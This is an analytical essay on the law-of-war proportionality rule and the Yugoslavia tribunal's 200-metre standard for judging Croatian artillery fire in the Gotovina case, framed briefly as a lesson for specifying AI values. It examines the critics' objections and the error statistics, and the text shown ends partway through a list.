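# Can proportionality in war be fixed as a number? The tribunal record and its lessons for specifying the values of AI systems

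## What does the proportionality rule ask of an attacker?

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, forbids armies to aim at civilians but permits some attacks on lawful targets that are likely to kill or injure civilians nearby. Under the proportionality rule, the expected civilian harm from such an attack must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage that the attacker anticipates. The rule gives no figure for what counts as excessive. It binds all sides in every armed conflict, by treaty or by custom, and commanders apply it daily.

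People have tried to express proportionality as a number. Armed forces have set limits on the civilian deaths a commander may accept without asking a superior. In 2011 judges at the United Nations tribunal for Yugoslavia used a distance of 200 metres to judge the shelling of four Croatian towns, and appeal judges rejected that standard a year later. People who build AI systems face a similar problem when they try to turn "do not do excessive harm" into an instruction that can guide a machine's behaviour. Whether a number can capture the proportionality rule depends on what the rule requires, so this section starts with its wording.

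### The wording of the test

States first wrote the rule into a treaty in 1977, in the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The text, published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) as *Additional Protocol I of 1977* (1977), has the rule in two places. Article 51(5)(b) covers any attack that "may be expected to cause" incidental civilian deaths, injuries or property damage, singly or together, if the harm would be "excessive" when weighed against the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack not to launch one that fails this test, and to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that it will fail the test.

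The words "expected" and "anticipated" concern the time before the attack, so the legal test is what the attacker could reasonably have known when deciding to attack. The eventual death toll does not settle the matter. Twelve states, including Australia, Germany and the United Kingdom, made declarations on this point when they ratified the treaty, according to Gisel's *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, an account of a 2016 meeting in Quebec of about twenty military, government and academic experts.

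An attacker has to decide how likely an outcome must be before it counts. Wright (2012), in *‘Excessive’ ambiguity*, reports that a group of experts convened at Harvard took "expected" to mean more likely than not. Read literally, that would let a commander ignore a 40% chance of killing fifty people, which seems a strange result. On the military side of the comparison, prosecutors at the Yugoslavia tribunal argued instead that the value of a target should fall as the chance of missing it rises. On that approach, an attacker weighs the size of each outcome together with its probability.

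Incidental harm, often called collateral damage, is the civilian death, injury or damage that an attack on a military target causes. A civilian is roughly anyone outside the armed forces, and an attacker in doubt must presume that a person is a civilian. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. It is less settled which harms count beyond the immediate deaths and injuries. The experts whom Gisel recorded debated mental harm, displacement and the later effects of a strike, such as a hospital losing electricity after an attack on a power plant. They mostly agreed that a civilian life counts the same whether the person is young or old, friendly or hostile to the attacker, though one expert would have given extra weight to medical staff.

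The advantage weighed against civilian harm must be military, and it must be "concrete and direct". In its 1987 commentary on the Protocol, the ICRC took these words to mean an advantage that is "substantial and relatively close". Hopes of a political settlement do not count, nor does damage to civilian morale. But lawyers disagree about how broadly an attacker may assess the advantage. Ten states declared that they would count the advantage expected from an attack as a whole, and the usual illustration is the Allied bombing around the Pas de Calais in 1944. Those raids made little sense as separate strikes, but together they were meant to persuade the Germans that the landing would come there and not in Normandy. Wright, a US military lawyer who had advised a division headquarters in Iraq, thought American doctrine took the idea too far by allowing commanders to count gains that might arise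 only in the future.

The treaty does not define "excessive". In April 2007, during a training course before his deployment, Wright asked a panel of an Israeli military planner, an ICRC legal adviser and a prominent American commentator whether there was any consensus on what it meant. Their answers set very different thresholds, from damage that would "shock the conscience" through "clearly unreasonable" to just "unreasonable". Military manuals do not help much, since their examples tend to be easy. For example, an army may not flatten a village to kill one sniper, but it may bomb an ammunition dump even if a farmer is ploughing the field beside it.

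Whether civilian harm is "excessive" depends on the importance of the target as well as the extent of the harm. The Harvard group held that even extensive civilian harm can be lawful if the target matters enough, and that slight harm can be excessive if the target hardly matters. The ICRC's commentary disputes the first point, denying that the Protocol can justify extensive civilian losses. The attacker has to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, two unlike things, rather than compare dead civilians with dead soldiers. The commentary accepts that commanders have a "fairly broad margin of judgement" in doing this, but limits that margin by appealing to common sense and good faith. Gisel also quotes its advice that in doubtful cases "the interests of the civilian population should prevail". The commentary dates from 1987 and has not yet been replaced, though the ICRC has completed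 new commentaries on the four Geneva Conventions and is turning to the Protocols next.

Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, a disproportionate attack is a war crime only if the attacker launched it intentionally, knowing that it would cause harm "clearly excessive" in relation to the "overall" military advantage. The experts in Quebec agreed that "clearly" is part of the definition of the crime but not of the underlying rule. An attack can therefore break the law of war without making anyone guilty of this crime, so an acquittal does not show that the attack was lawful.

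### One strike and four tests

Proportionality is easy to confuse with related rules, partly because the same attack can break several rules at once. An invented case helps to separate them.

Suppose an army finds an enemy mortar, mounted on a truck, in the garage of an apartment block where twelve civilians sleep. The army has a guided bomb that will land within a few metres of the truck, and the blast will almost certainly bring the building down. The mortar is one of dozens and has nearly run out of shells. The army has checked the target carefully. It has no smaller weapon that would destroy the mortar, it will not get another chance, and a warning to the residents would prompt the crew to drive away.

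Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. The strike meets this duty because the army is aiming at the mortar. The mortar is a military objective because it contributes to the enemy's military action and destroying it would offer a definite advantage. The army knows that the twelve residents will probably die, but they are not its target.

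The strike also complies with the ban on indiscriminate attacks. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, or uses a weapon that cannot be directed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. A guided bomb aimed at one truck meets none of these conditions. Article 51(5) of the treaty also classes as indiscriminate any bombardment that treats several clearly separate military targets in a town as one, and any disproportionate attack. The first, narrower definition is more useful because it separates the question of where and how someone aimed from the question of how much harm the target was worth.

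The attacker must also take precautions. It must do everything feasible to verify the target, and choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. It must give effective warning where circumstances permit, and when several targets offer a similar advantage, it must choose the one that endangers civilians least. Feasibility is often disputed; the ICRC's online casebook lists the target's importance and urgency among the factors that affect it. On the facts given, the army has done what it could. The duty to take precautions is separate from proportionality and comes before it, as Wright stresses. An attacker must first reduce the harm as far as is feasible and then ask whether the remainder is excessive, so an attack whose harm is not excessive still breaches the duty if a less harmful way was open.

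The strike passes the first three tests, but twelve people would still die for the sake of destroying one mortar with a handful of shells. No formula can prove that this is excessive, but it looks excessive, and if it is, the strike fails the fourth test and the army must not drop the bomb.

Small changes in the facts move the failure elsewhere:

- If the mortar is about to shell a bridge that a whole battalion has to cross at dawn, the advantage is far greater, and the same twelve expected deaths might not be excessive.
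- If the crew drives the truck to an empty quarry every morning, and striking it there would serve just as well, then bombing the garage at night breaks the duty to take precautions. That is so even if twelve deaths would not have been excessive.
- If the army fires a salvo of unguided rockets that could come down anywhere in the district, the attack is indiscriminate, even if by luck the rockets hurt nobody.
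- If the commander's real purpose is to kill the residents, the attack violates distinction, and the destruction of the mortar does not rescue it.

The original strike also shows that the rule depends on the harm an attacker expects, not the harm that results. Suppose the twelve residents had left that evening without the army noticing. Nobody would have died, but the decision to bomb would have been just as unlawful. Now suppose the army had made proper checks and had good reason to think the block was empty, but a family had just taken shelter there. Their deaths would be terrible, but would not by themselves show that anyone broke the proportionality rule.

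### The Yugoslavia tribunal

Much of the case law on these rules comes from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The UN Security Council created it in 1993 to try individuals for war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide in the wars that followed the country's break-up. It sat in The Hague and closed at the end of 2017. Three judges in a trial chamber, sitting without a jury, heard the witnesses, made findings of fact and gave a reasoned written judgment. Either side could then appeal to the Appeals Chamber, where five judges reviewed the judgment, without a retrial, for errors of law that invalidated the decision and errors of fact that caused a miscarriage of justice. Both chambers could decide by majority.

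In the case of Prlić and others, over the shelling of East Mostar in Bosnia, the trial judges found in 2013 that heavy and repeated artillery fire must have caused excessive harm to civilians. In 2017, as Gisel recounts, the Appeals Chamber held that they had made an error of law, because they had never determined what military advantage the attackers anticipated and so had nothing to compare the harm with. But the Appeals Chamber let the finding of an unlawful attack on civilians stand, since the evidence as a whole showed that the shelling was indiscriminate, and the test for that is distinct from the proportionality test.

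### Four jobs for a number

Modern targeting uses numbers throughout, so how a given number is used matters more than whether the law of war allows numbers at all. Four uses are worth distinguishing, and all of them could occur in the garage strike.

A factual estimate describes the world, for example that a bomb will land within five metres of its aim point or that twelve people will probably die. Such estimates can be good or bad, and evidence can correct them. The US military produces them with a five-step procedure, which begins by checking that the target is valid and ends, where some harm is unavoidable, with an estimate of casualties. Wright found the procedure useful but pointed out that it gives the commander this estimate without defining what counts as excessive.

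An evidential cut-off, such as the Yugoslavia tribunal's 200 metres, is a number beyond which someone draws a particular inference. An investigator who comes to the street a month later might find a crater 300 metres from the garage. If her rule is that a bomb of this type landing more than 50 metres from the garage was not aimed at it, she will infer that the attacker was aiming at something else. Whether or not her rule is sound, it concerns aim, so it bears primarily on distinction and indiscriminate attack.

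A review trigger uses a number to determine who must approve a strike. An army might order that any strike expected to kill more than ten civilians go to a general for approval. The strike in our example, with twelve expected deaths, would go to the general, who would face the same question the commander had. The Harvard experts were explicit that such thresholds neither replace the proportionality assessment nor make an attack lawful. This sort of trigger also leaves out military advantage, so it treats the nearly useless mortar and the one threatening the battalion alike.

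An exchange rate states how much of one value an attacker may give up for a unit of another. Write H for the expected incidental harm, A for the anticipated military advantage on some common scale, and r for the rate. The attack is then excessive whenever

H > r × A

If the mortar counts as one unit of advantage and r is three civilian lives per unit, the limit is three and the strike is unlawful. If r is twenty, the strike may go ahead. Better intelligence can improve the estimate of H, and perhaps of some parts of A. It cannot determine r, because r is the commander's judgment of what counts as "excessive", not a fact about the garage, the bomb or the enemy.

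Weighing H against A would still require a judgment even if both were measured in the same unit. An expert in Quebec raised the case of a strike that would kill some civilians in order to stop an enemy attack on others. Here H and A are both numbers of civilian lives, but as Gisel notes, the question of how to balance them remains. Someone still has to decide whether an army may kill ten bystanders to save eleven people, or only to save fifty. Of the four kinds of number, only the exchange rate would express the proportionality judgment itself in figures. However exact the other three are, someone would still have to make that judgment.

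## Where did the 200-metre standard come from, and what did it measure?

The 200-metre standard was an evidential cut-off that three trial judges used to decide what Croatian gunners, firing from up to 27 kilometres away, had been aiming at in August 1995. The judges had only part of the gunners' paperwork, so they inferred the targets from testimony about where some of the shells had landed. To do that, they needed to know how far from its target a shell could land by accident.

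### Operation Storm and an ambiguous order

Croatia launched Operation Storm on 4 August 1995 to retake the Krajina, a largely Serb region that had declared itself a separate republic. According to the appeal judgment of the Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY) in *Prosecutor v. Ante Gotovina, Mladen Markač* (2012), the major part of the operation ran until 7 August, and General Ante Gotovina commanded it in the southern Krajina. Two days before the attack, Gotovina ordered his artillery to hit the enemy's front line, command posts and firing positions, and to put five named towns, including the breakaway republic's capital, Knin, "under artillery fire".

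Much of the trial was about what he meant by that phrase. Harry Konings, a Dutch lieutenant-colonel whom the prosecution called as its artillery expert, read it as permission to fire at random into the towns. He testified that he would have expected such an order to name the military targets in each town and the intended effect on them, and that the wording reminded him of the shelling he had witnessed for five months in Sarajevo (ICTY, 2009). Marko Rajčić, Gotovina's chief of artillery, testified that the gunners had understood the phrase much more narrowly, as an instruction to keep up disruptive fire on targets that the army had already chosen and plotted by coordinates.

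In ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Ante Gotovina, Ivan Čermak, Mladen Markač* (2011), the judges thought the order's wording alone favoured Konings. But this was a criminal trial, so if Rajčić's innocent explanation was a reasonable reading of the evidence as a whole, they had to give Gotovina the benefit of it. They tested Rajčić's explanation by comparing where the shells fell with where the army said it had meant to hit.

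Better records might have made the 200-metre standard unnecessary. In 2008 the prosecution asked the judges to order Croatia to hand over missing artillery documents. According to ICTY's *Judgement Summary for Gotovina et al* (2011), some of these surfaced gradually and others never did, and in 2010 the judges refused to make the order. For Knin, the judges had two target lists from before June 1995 and partial firing reports, some of them coded. For Benkovac and Obrovac, they had no reports from the units that fired.

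The judges found that the Croatian army fired at least 600 projectiles into Knin on 4 August and at least 300 more the next day. It used 130-millimetre guns from 25 and 27 kilometres away, and truck-mounted BM-21 rocket launchers from 18 to 20 kilometres. Only 50 to 150 Serb soldiers and police were in the town when the operation began, although they included part of the Krajina Serb army's main staff.

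### From the accuracy evidence to 200 metres

None of these weapons fired guided ammunition, so the judges could infer little from a crater without knowing the weapon's range of error. Three witnesses gave them figures relevant to that error.

Konings discussed an unguided 155-millimetre shell fired from 14.5 kilometres. Factors within the gun and ammunition could shift the impact by up to 55 metres in range and five metres sideways. External factors, such as muzzle velocity, wind speed, air temperature and air density, could each shift it by a further 18 to 60 metres. Gunners can measure some of these in advance and correct for them.

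Rajčić gave figures for the actual weapon at close to the actual distance. He said that a 130-millimetre gun firing from 26 kilometres has an error of about 70 to 75 metres in distance and about 15 metres along the axis. He and Konings said that the rocket launchers covered a broader area than the guns, but neither said how much broader.

The third figure came from Andrew Leslie, a Canadian general who had served with the UN peacekeepers in the area. He considered it "acceptable" for a first shot from either type of weapon to land within 400 metres of its target. His answer was awkward for the prosecution, which had called him as a witness. According to SENSE's courtroom report *Croatian Artillery Was 'Baffling'*, he testified that he and his fellow peacekeepers could not work out what the Croatian army was trying to hit. The judges gave his 400 metres little weight because he had not appeared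 as an artillery expert and had not explained which sources of error he was counting.

In paragraph 1898 of the judgment, the judges conceded that the variation was "difficult to delimit precisely", since it depended on factors about which they had no detailed evidence. Having evaluated all the evidence, they then considered it "a reasonable interpretation" that shells landing within 200 metres of an identified target had been deliberately fired at that target. They cited no witness for the figure and showed no calculation.

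If the four external factors named above all pushed a shell the same way as the internal error, it would stray 55 + 4 × 18 = 127 metres with Konings's lowest values and 55 + 4 × 60 = 295 metres with his highest. Independent errors partly cancel, though, and the usual way to combine them is to take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives only 66 to 132 metres. So 200 metres is generous if the errors are independent but may be too strict if they all push the same way, and nobody settled at trial which assumption was right. These estimates are rough, and Konings's values are for a different gun at little more than half the distance.

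On appeal, the two sides disagreed about where the figure came from, as shown by the extracts from the appeal judgment in Voudouri's *ICTY, The Prosecutor v. Gotovina and Markač*. The prosecution said that the trial judges had started from the estimates of Konings and Rajčić and then allowed for other things that reduce accuracy, arriving at a presumption "generous and favourable to Gotovina". Gotovina replied that no evidence suggested 200 metres. The prosecution's account is a plausible guess, since 200 is well over twice Rajčić's figure, but the trial judgment does not contain this reasoning.

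The court had also heard Konings testify that forces in Afghanistan used a larger figure, 500 metres, as the safety distance for unguided artillery. If civilians were within 500 metres of a target, only the commander of the international force could permit the guns to fire. This is what the previous section called a review trigger. It applies before anyone fires, whereas the 200 metres applied only afterwards, to craters. The safety distance has to allow for fragments as well as misses, because Konings said that a shell throws out thousands of fragments, which can travel several hundred metres.

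### What the judges did with the craters

In Knin, the judges first used the cut-off in the Croatians' favour, accepting that projectiles landing within 200 metres of the army headquarters, two barracks, the police station, the railway station and several other places had been aimed at them. They also gave the Croatians the benefit of most doubts about whether these places were proper targets. For example, they had no proof that a local factory was making weapons parts, but accepted that the Croatians might have believed in good faith that shelling it would bring a definite military advantage.

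That left the shells that had landed further away. The distances below run from the nearest target that Rajčić had identified.

| Where shells landed in Knin | Number | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Near the European monitoring mission's building | about 40 | about 300 m |
| A house | at least 1 | about 300 m |
| Eastern edge of town, by a railway fuel store | at least 1 | about 350 m |
| Beside the hospital | at least 4 | about 450 m |
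| Near the cemetery | at least 1 | about 700 m |
| Field in front of the UN compound | at least 3 | not given |

A monastery about 200 metres from the edge of the field and the barracks across the road were both on the army's old target lists. But Rajčić had testified that the army did not fire at either of them during the operation, so the judges could not treat the three shells as near misses.

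A shell was not unlawful merely because it landed outside the 200 metres. In paragraph 1906 the judges considered whether error or inaccuracy could account for these impacts, and concluded that it could not. At least 50 shells had landed in places 300 to 700 metres from any target, and those places were scattered around the southern, eastern and northern outskirts. On at least two occasions, an artillery unit had also reported firing at Knin, or its general area, without naming a target.

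These reasons vary in strength. The 40 shells near the monitoring mission make up most of the total, but they may not be 40 separate pieces of evidence, because a wind that the gunners failed to measure could push every shell in a salvo the same way. It is harder for such an error to explain the spread of shells around the town or the precision the army showed elsewhere. SENSE's *Accurate Fire on Military Targets, Random Targeting of Civilians* reports that Mile Mrkšić, who had commanded the Krajina Serb army and testified for Gotovina's defence, called the opening fire on military targets "incredibly accurate" and said that random fire on the town had followed.

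The firing reports add less evidence than they seem to. Earlier in the judgment, the judges said they could not tell from the reports alone whether the unit had treated the whole town as its target or had just left out details, so they would decide in light of where the shells fell. But when they explained why the shells fell there, they counted the reports as one of their reasons. Two uncertain pieces of evidence can properly support each other, and courts often rely on this. Here, though, the judges' interpretation of each depended on the other, and the 200-metre standard had already determined which impacts needed explaining.

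Any cut-off from 200 to just under 300 metres would have sorted the measured sites in Knin the same way. But Leslie's 400 metres would have covered about 42 of the 50 shells, leaving out those near the hospital and the cemetery and the three in the field.

The judges next considered whether these places held any other targets worth shelling. Artillery can fire at moving vehicles, and one shell had hit a police car in the east of the town. But the judges found no proof that Croatian observers could see into Knin on 4 August, and very little Serb military traffic for them to see. They therefore rejected the claim that the army could in good faith have expected a military advantage from these impacts. They added in a footnote that if the weapons were so inaccurate that shells could miss by 700 metres, the court would have had to ask whether an army may use them against specific targets inside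 a town.

The judges applied the same standard to the other three towns on thinner evidence. The guns were about 19 kilometres from Benkovac and 23 from Gračac, but the judges referred back to their discussion of accuracy at Knin and did not work out a new margin for either town. Their findings also depended heavily on what they counted as a target. Shells hit a firemen's hall in Benkovac at least 500 metres from anything on Rajčić's list, but the judges gave the army the benefit of the doubt because the hall appeared on another list and housed defence offices. They did not do so for two factories and a cold store, which had no military use and were about 700 metres from the nearest target, or for a health clinic in Obrovac only 200 to 300 metres from one.

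*Hardly the Tadić of Targeting* (Ariav 2015) reports that the trial established the landing places of 154 shells out of more than 1,200 fired at the four towns. The judges acknowledged that the number of civilian places hit might look small beside the total, but answered that they knew where only some of the shells had fallen, that a considerable portion of the known sites were civilian, and that even a few shells can do great harm to people nearby. The first two points are fair, but they do not show whether the 154 shells were typical. Observers were more likely to notice shells near the buildings where they lived and worked, and the largest group in Knin fell beside the monitors' building.

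Having rejected Rajčić's explanation, the judges read the order literally. They found that the Croatian forces had treated the four towns themselves as targets, which made the shelling an indiscriminate attack and an unlawful attack on civilians. The ICTY Office of the Prosecutor had argued for the same conclusion in its *Prosecution's Public Redacted Final Trial Brief* (2010), but Gotovina complained on appeal that the judges had invented the site-by-site method themselves.

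This analysis concerned only aim, so it did not need a figure for civilian deaths. The cut-off measured a shell's distance from a target regardless of the harm it did, so a shell that killed a family 150 metres from a barracks was within the cut-off, while one that landed in an empty field 300 metres away was not. When the judges listed the legitimate targets in Knin, they noted that they were not yet ruling on whether the attacks on those targets were proportionate.

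### The shells aimed at Milan Martić

They made that ruling for only one target, Milan Martić, the president of the breakaway republic. On 4 August, the Croatian army fired twelve 130-millimetre shells at his apartment, on two occasions between 7:30 and 8 in the morning. That evening it fired an unknown number at another part of Knin where intelligence had placed him.

The judges accepted that shelling Martić's home could disrupt his ability to move, communicate and command, and that this was a definite military advantage. Some of the shells landed within 200 metres of the apartment, so under the cut-off they counted as fired at a lawful target, but the judges still had to decide whether the attack was proportionate.

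The army had rather little to gain from the shelling. Rajčić admitted that the chance of hitting Martić with artillery was very slight, and said the aim was to harass him and put him under pressure. The apartment was in an otherwise civilian block, both areas were mainly residential, and the army could reasonably have expected people to be on the streets at those hours. Firing heavy shells into these areas from about 25 kilometres away created "a significant risk of a high number of civilian casualties". The judges found this risk excessive in relation to the advantage the army anticipated (paragraph 1910).

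The only numbers in the judges' reasoning describe the facts: twelve shells, their calibre, the distance and the time of day. The judges did not estimate how many civilians would probably die, put a value on disrupting Martić or set an exchange rate between the two. They did judge the attack by the harm the army could expect, as the rule requires, but only briefly. Rajčić had testified that the army took proportionality into account when it chose the target, and the judges did not explain how much smaller the risk, or how much greater the gain, would have had to be for them to agree with him. On the law, they cited Article 51 of the first Additional Protocol and the evidence of two experts, Konings and Geoffrey Corn. IWPR's *Gotovina Defence Seek to Counter Random Shelling Claims* describes Corn as a former US military legal adviser who had approached the defence after finding what he said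 were mistakes in Konings's analysis.

The judges called the finding an "indicative example" and declined to rule on the proportionality of any other attack in Knin. They used it mainly as further evidence about the army's attitude, reasoning that gunners who paid little or no regard to civilians around Martić's apartment were more likely to have treated the whole town as a target.

### From the shelling to a 24-year sentence

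Ariav points out that Gotovina was not formally charged with the war crime of attacking civilians. The unlawful shelling entered the case as a form of persecution, which is a crime against humanity, and as the means by which Croatia had deported Serbs. The doctrine of joint criminal enterprise tied all this to Gotovina. It makes a person responsible for crimes that a group commits in pursuit of a shared criminal purpose, if he shares that purpose and contributes significantly to it. Its extended form also covers crimes outside the plan that were a foreseeable result of it.

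The alleged purpose was the permanent removal of the Krajina's Serb civilians by force or threat of force. Much of the direct evidence came from a meeting on the island of Brioni on 31 July 1995, where President Franjo Tuđman discussed the coming operation with his generals. Tuđman said that the civilians should have "a way out". Gotovina answered that many were already leaving Knin and that, if the pressure continued, hardly any would remain except those who had no way to leave. These remarks could describe a plan to expel people or a plan to let them escape the fighting. The judges considered the minutes alongside what followed, including the artillery attacks they had just found unlawful and Croatia's later efforts to stop the Serbs returning, and concluded that the plan was to expel them.

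The shelling also accounted for most of the deportation. The judges found that fear of it had left people in the four towns with no real choice but to go, and that Croatian forces had deported at least 20,000 Serbs in August 1995 through the shelling and other crimes. But according to Voudouri's extracts, the judges did not call it deportation when people had fled artillery fire that they did not find unlawful.

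The judges found that Gotovina's order to shell Knin, Benkovac and Obrovac was in itself a significant contribution to the enterprise. They also held against him his part in planning the operation and his failure to make a serious effort to stop or follow up his soldiers' crimes. They convicted him of persecution and deportation as part of the common purpose, and of murder, plunder, wanton destruction and cruel treatment as its foreseeable results. The ICTY press release *Tribunal Convicts Gotovina and Markač, Acquits Čermak* (15 April 2011) gives the sentences as 24 years for Gotovina and 18 for Mladen Markač, who had commanded the Special Police and ordered the shelling of Gračac. The third defendant, Ivan Čermak, was acquitted.

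Gotovina's 24-year sentence was a single term for all his crimes, so nobody can say how much of it was for the shelling. But the rest of the case depended heavily on the shelling, and the finding that the shelling was unlawful depended on the trial judges' analysis of the impact sites. Ariav thinks the judges did not feel able to convict Gotovina without that analysis. In 2012 the Appeals Chamber rejected the 200-metre standard and overturned his convictions as a result.

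## What did military lawyers object to, and how well do the objections hold?

Lawyers who had advised armies began attacking the trial judgment well before the appeal judges ruled on it. On 4 November 2011, a group of them met for a day at Emory University's law school. Blank (2012), who directs the clinic that convened the meeting, summarised its report in *On Determining Whether Artillery Fire Was Directed at Civilians Purposefully*.

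On 13 January 2012 Blank and eleven other experts, who were not parties to the case, submitted an amicus curiae ("friend of the court") brief asking the Appeals Chamber to reject the findings of unlawful shelling. In *Margin of Error*, Huffman (2012), a retired US general who had signed the brief, wanted the judgment set aside and noted that few judicial opinions apply the law of war to artillery tactics. In *The Law of Operational Targeting*, Corn and Corn (2012) argued that lawyers should view the rules on targeting through an "operational lens", an idea behind much of this criticism.

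The four texts came from overlapping groups of people, so they should not count as separate opinions. Vukic (2012), a blogger who supported the generals, reports in *Criticism of the April 2011 ICTY's Gotovina decision* that six of the brief's twelve signatories had been at the Emory meeting. Geoffrey Corn signed the brief, co-wrote the article and had been Gotovina's expert witness at trial. These connections are a reason to check the arguments carefully, but some of the arguments are good.

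### The missing basis for 200 metres

The simplest objection came from Corn (2012), who wrote in *Amicus Brief Challenging the ICTY's Ruling on Distinction in Gotovina* that he was "stunned" to see the judges accept most of his opinion and then convict on a range of error that no evidence supported. According to SENSE's *American Experts*, the brief added that military practice had never established such a limit. At the appeal hearing in May 2012, prosecutor Douglas Stringer answered that the judges had based the figure on the evidence of the prosecution's military expert.

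Corn was right, because the judges never explained how they got from that expert's figures to 200 metres. The Appeals Chamber accepted the objection that November. But this does not show that the true figure was larger. The defence preferred the 400 metres that General Leslie had called acceptable for a first shot, but that figure was an officer's view of what is acceptable, not a measurement of how shells scatter.

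The critics also complained that a single distance ignored battlefield conditions. This objection is also sound, but it does not always help the defence. The prosecution's expert, Konings, testified that errors grow with distance, as ICTY's *Judgement* (2012) records. If they grow in proportion to distance, and 200 metres was right for guns firing at Knin from 27 kilometres, the matching figure for the guns 19 kilometres from Benkovac would be about 140 metres. The judges would then have been more lenient there than their own standard required. For the rocket launchers, which scatter more widely than the guns, 200 metres may have been too strict. In Obrovac the judges did not know which weapons the army had fired or from how far away, so nobody can say whether 200 metres was too strict or too lenient there.

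The method of firing also matters. According to the ICTY transcript of the appeal hearing, Gotovina's lawyers said that witnesses had seen "bracketing fire" in Knin. To bracket a target, gunners fire beyond it and short of it, watch where the shells land, and close the gap, so an early round can land well away from the target even if they are aiming properly. A cut-off applied to each crater treats that early round the same as the final one.

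### Five per cent of what?

The most common objection was that the judges had inferred a criminal purpose from a few stray shells. The Emory experts put the share of shells that landed more than 200 metres from a legitimate target at just under 5%, while Corn and the brief put it at 4%. Corn wrote that the evidence "conclusively established" that the army had fired at least 96% of its projectiles at legitimate targets.

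According to ICTY's *Judgement* (2011), the judges located only some of the 900 or more projectiles fired at Knin. They therefore did not establish Corn's figure of 96%, which includes every shell whose landing place was unknown. A criminal court must not hold those shells against the accused, but they are not evidence that he aimed well.

The percentages are unreliable. For Knin alone, 50 stray shells out of 900 is 5.6%. Corn may have reached about 4% by dividing Knin's 50 by the 1,200 or so shells fired at all the towns, though he does not show his calculation. A commenter who defended the Emory report online gave the total as 65 strays out of 1,200, with 13 in Benkovac and two in Obrovac. Those and Knin's 50 add up to 65, which leaves none for Gračac, although the judges found that several shells had landed away from any target there. The 1,200 is the sum of the judges' minimum counts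 for Knin, Benkovac and Gračac, and omits Obrovac. The 65 is also a minimum.

The choice of denominator makes a much bigger difference. According to SENSE's *Gotovina's Defense Denies Unlawful Attacks on Civilians*, the prosecution told the appeal judges that the trial had established exact impact sites for only 10% of the projectiles, and that half of those had hit civilian areas. Ariav's count of 154 located shells gives a similar result:

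| Stray shells as a share of | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All shells fired | 65 / 1,200 | 5.4% |
| Shells with a known landing place | 65 / 154 | 42% |

Neither percentage measures how often the army's shells landed far from a target. The first counts every unlocated shell as landing near a target. The second treats the located shells as typical, although observers were more likely to notice shells that fell near them. If 65 of the 154 located shells strayed, and the 1,046 unlocated shells could have landed anywhere, then on those counts alone the true share of strays could be anything from 5% to 93%. The top of that range is not believable, but the trial record does not narrow the range much.

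Gotovina's lawyers had one independent piece of evidence for a low figure. They told the appeal judges that UN military observers who investigated the shelling of Knin had found only three to five shells outside the "immediate vicinity" of military objectives. That is hard to reconcile with about 40 shells near the monitors' building, 300 metres from the nearest identified target, unless the observers counted 300 metres as "immediate vicinity".

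The true share helps show whether the army was shelling whole towns. The judges accepted ten targets in Knin. Circles with a 200-metre radius around them would cover at most 1.3 square kilometres. If the town covered four square kilometres (an assumed figure), an army firing at random would put about 70% of its shells outside the circles. A true share of 5% outside the circles would be strong evidence against random fire, while 42% would fit the judges' finding that the army had shelled its chosen targets and had also deliberately shelled areas with no target in them. So even a 95% rate of aimed fire would not have contradicted that finding, contrary to what the commenter thought, though it would have made error a more natural explanation for the remaining shells.

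The critics also tended to leave out evidence other than the craters. Corn himself listed Gotovina's order to put the towns under fire and the shelling of Martić's apartment as two other grounds for the finding. The judges also had reports in which a brigade located its rocket fire using a map marked with circles about 300 metres across. Aiming rockets by such a map would have been very inaccurate. But the judges could not tell whether the brigade had used it for aiming or only for reporting, so they again relied on the impact sites.

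In Opinio Juris' *Significant Problems with the Gotovina Expert Report (Updated)*, the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller accused the Emory experts of misdescribing the judgment. He pointed out that they cited none of its 2,685 paragraphs. They had also written that the judges' opinion rested "entirely" on an attack on civilians in Knin, when the judges had also relied on attacks on Benkovac and Obrovac. Heller was right, and he thought the omission serious because stray shells look less accidental when they recur in several towns. By May, Blank was writing of "Knin and a few other cities" in a piece that appears in Vukic (2012), *ICTY Croatian generals Gotovina and Markac appeals hearing live*.

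Heller's other correction is weaker. The Emory experts had said that all the army's pre-planned targets were lawful, and he replied that a factory and a cold store in Benkovac were on a Croatian list called "Jagoda" but had no military use. But the judges had found no proof that the army used that list for this operation. His point about a pattern across towns is also limited, because the judges used the same 200-metre distance to identify strays in every town. If that distance was too short, they would have wrongly counted shells as strays in all of them. None of Heller's corrections supplies the missing basis for the number, and he did not claim that they did.

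### How many misses should gunners expect?

Whether 50 distant shells point to bad aim or bad intent depends on how many an honest crew would have produced. A simple model gives a rough idea. It is an illustration and uses no measurements from the trial. Assume that every shell is aimed at a target, and that misses scatter around it in a circular normal pattern, the two-dimensional version of the bell curve. Let c be the median miss, so that half the shells land closer than c and half land further away. The share landing beyond a distance r is then

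0.5^((r/c)²)

With c = 100 metres and r = 200 metres, (r/c)² is 4 and 0.5⁴ is 1/16, so about 56 of 900 shells would land beyond 200 metres. The table gives the expected numbers for three values of c.

| Median miss | Beyond 200 m | Beyond 300 m | Beyond 450 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 m | 6 or 7 | fewer than 1 | fewer than 1 |
| 100 m | 56 | about 2 | fewer than 1 |
| 150 m | 262 | 56 | about 2 |

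Doubling the median miss from 75 to 150 metres multiplies the number of shells landing beyond the judges' 200-metre cut-off by 40. Fifty such shells in Knin would be strong evidence against the gunners if the median miss were 75 metres, but careful gunners would produce about that many if it were 100 metres.

However, the strays that the judges measured in Knin landed about 300 metres or more from the nearest target, rather than just beyond 200 metres. If the median miss were 100 metres, the model implies that only about two shells would land that far out by accident. If it were 150 metres, 56 would, but some 200 others would land between 200 and 300 metres, and the judges located none in that band in Knin. Their absence is weak evidence, because the judges could not locate most of the shells.

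The model leaves out several things, and most of them make distant misses easier to explain:

- **Aiming errors.** The model assumes that the gunners had the right coordinates. The Jagoda list placed the Benkovac police station about 150 metres south of where it stood. The judges noticed this, and accepted that the army might have been firing at the wrong spot by mistake.
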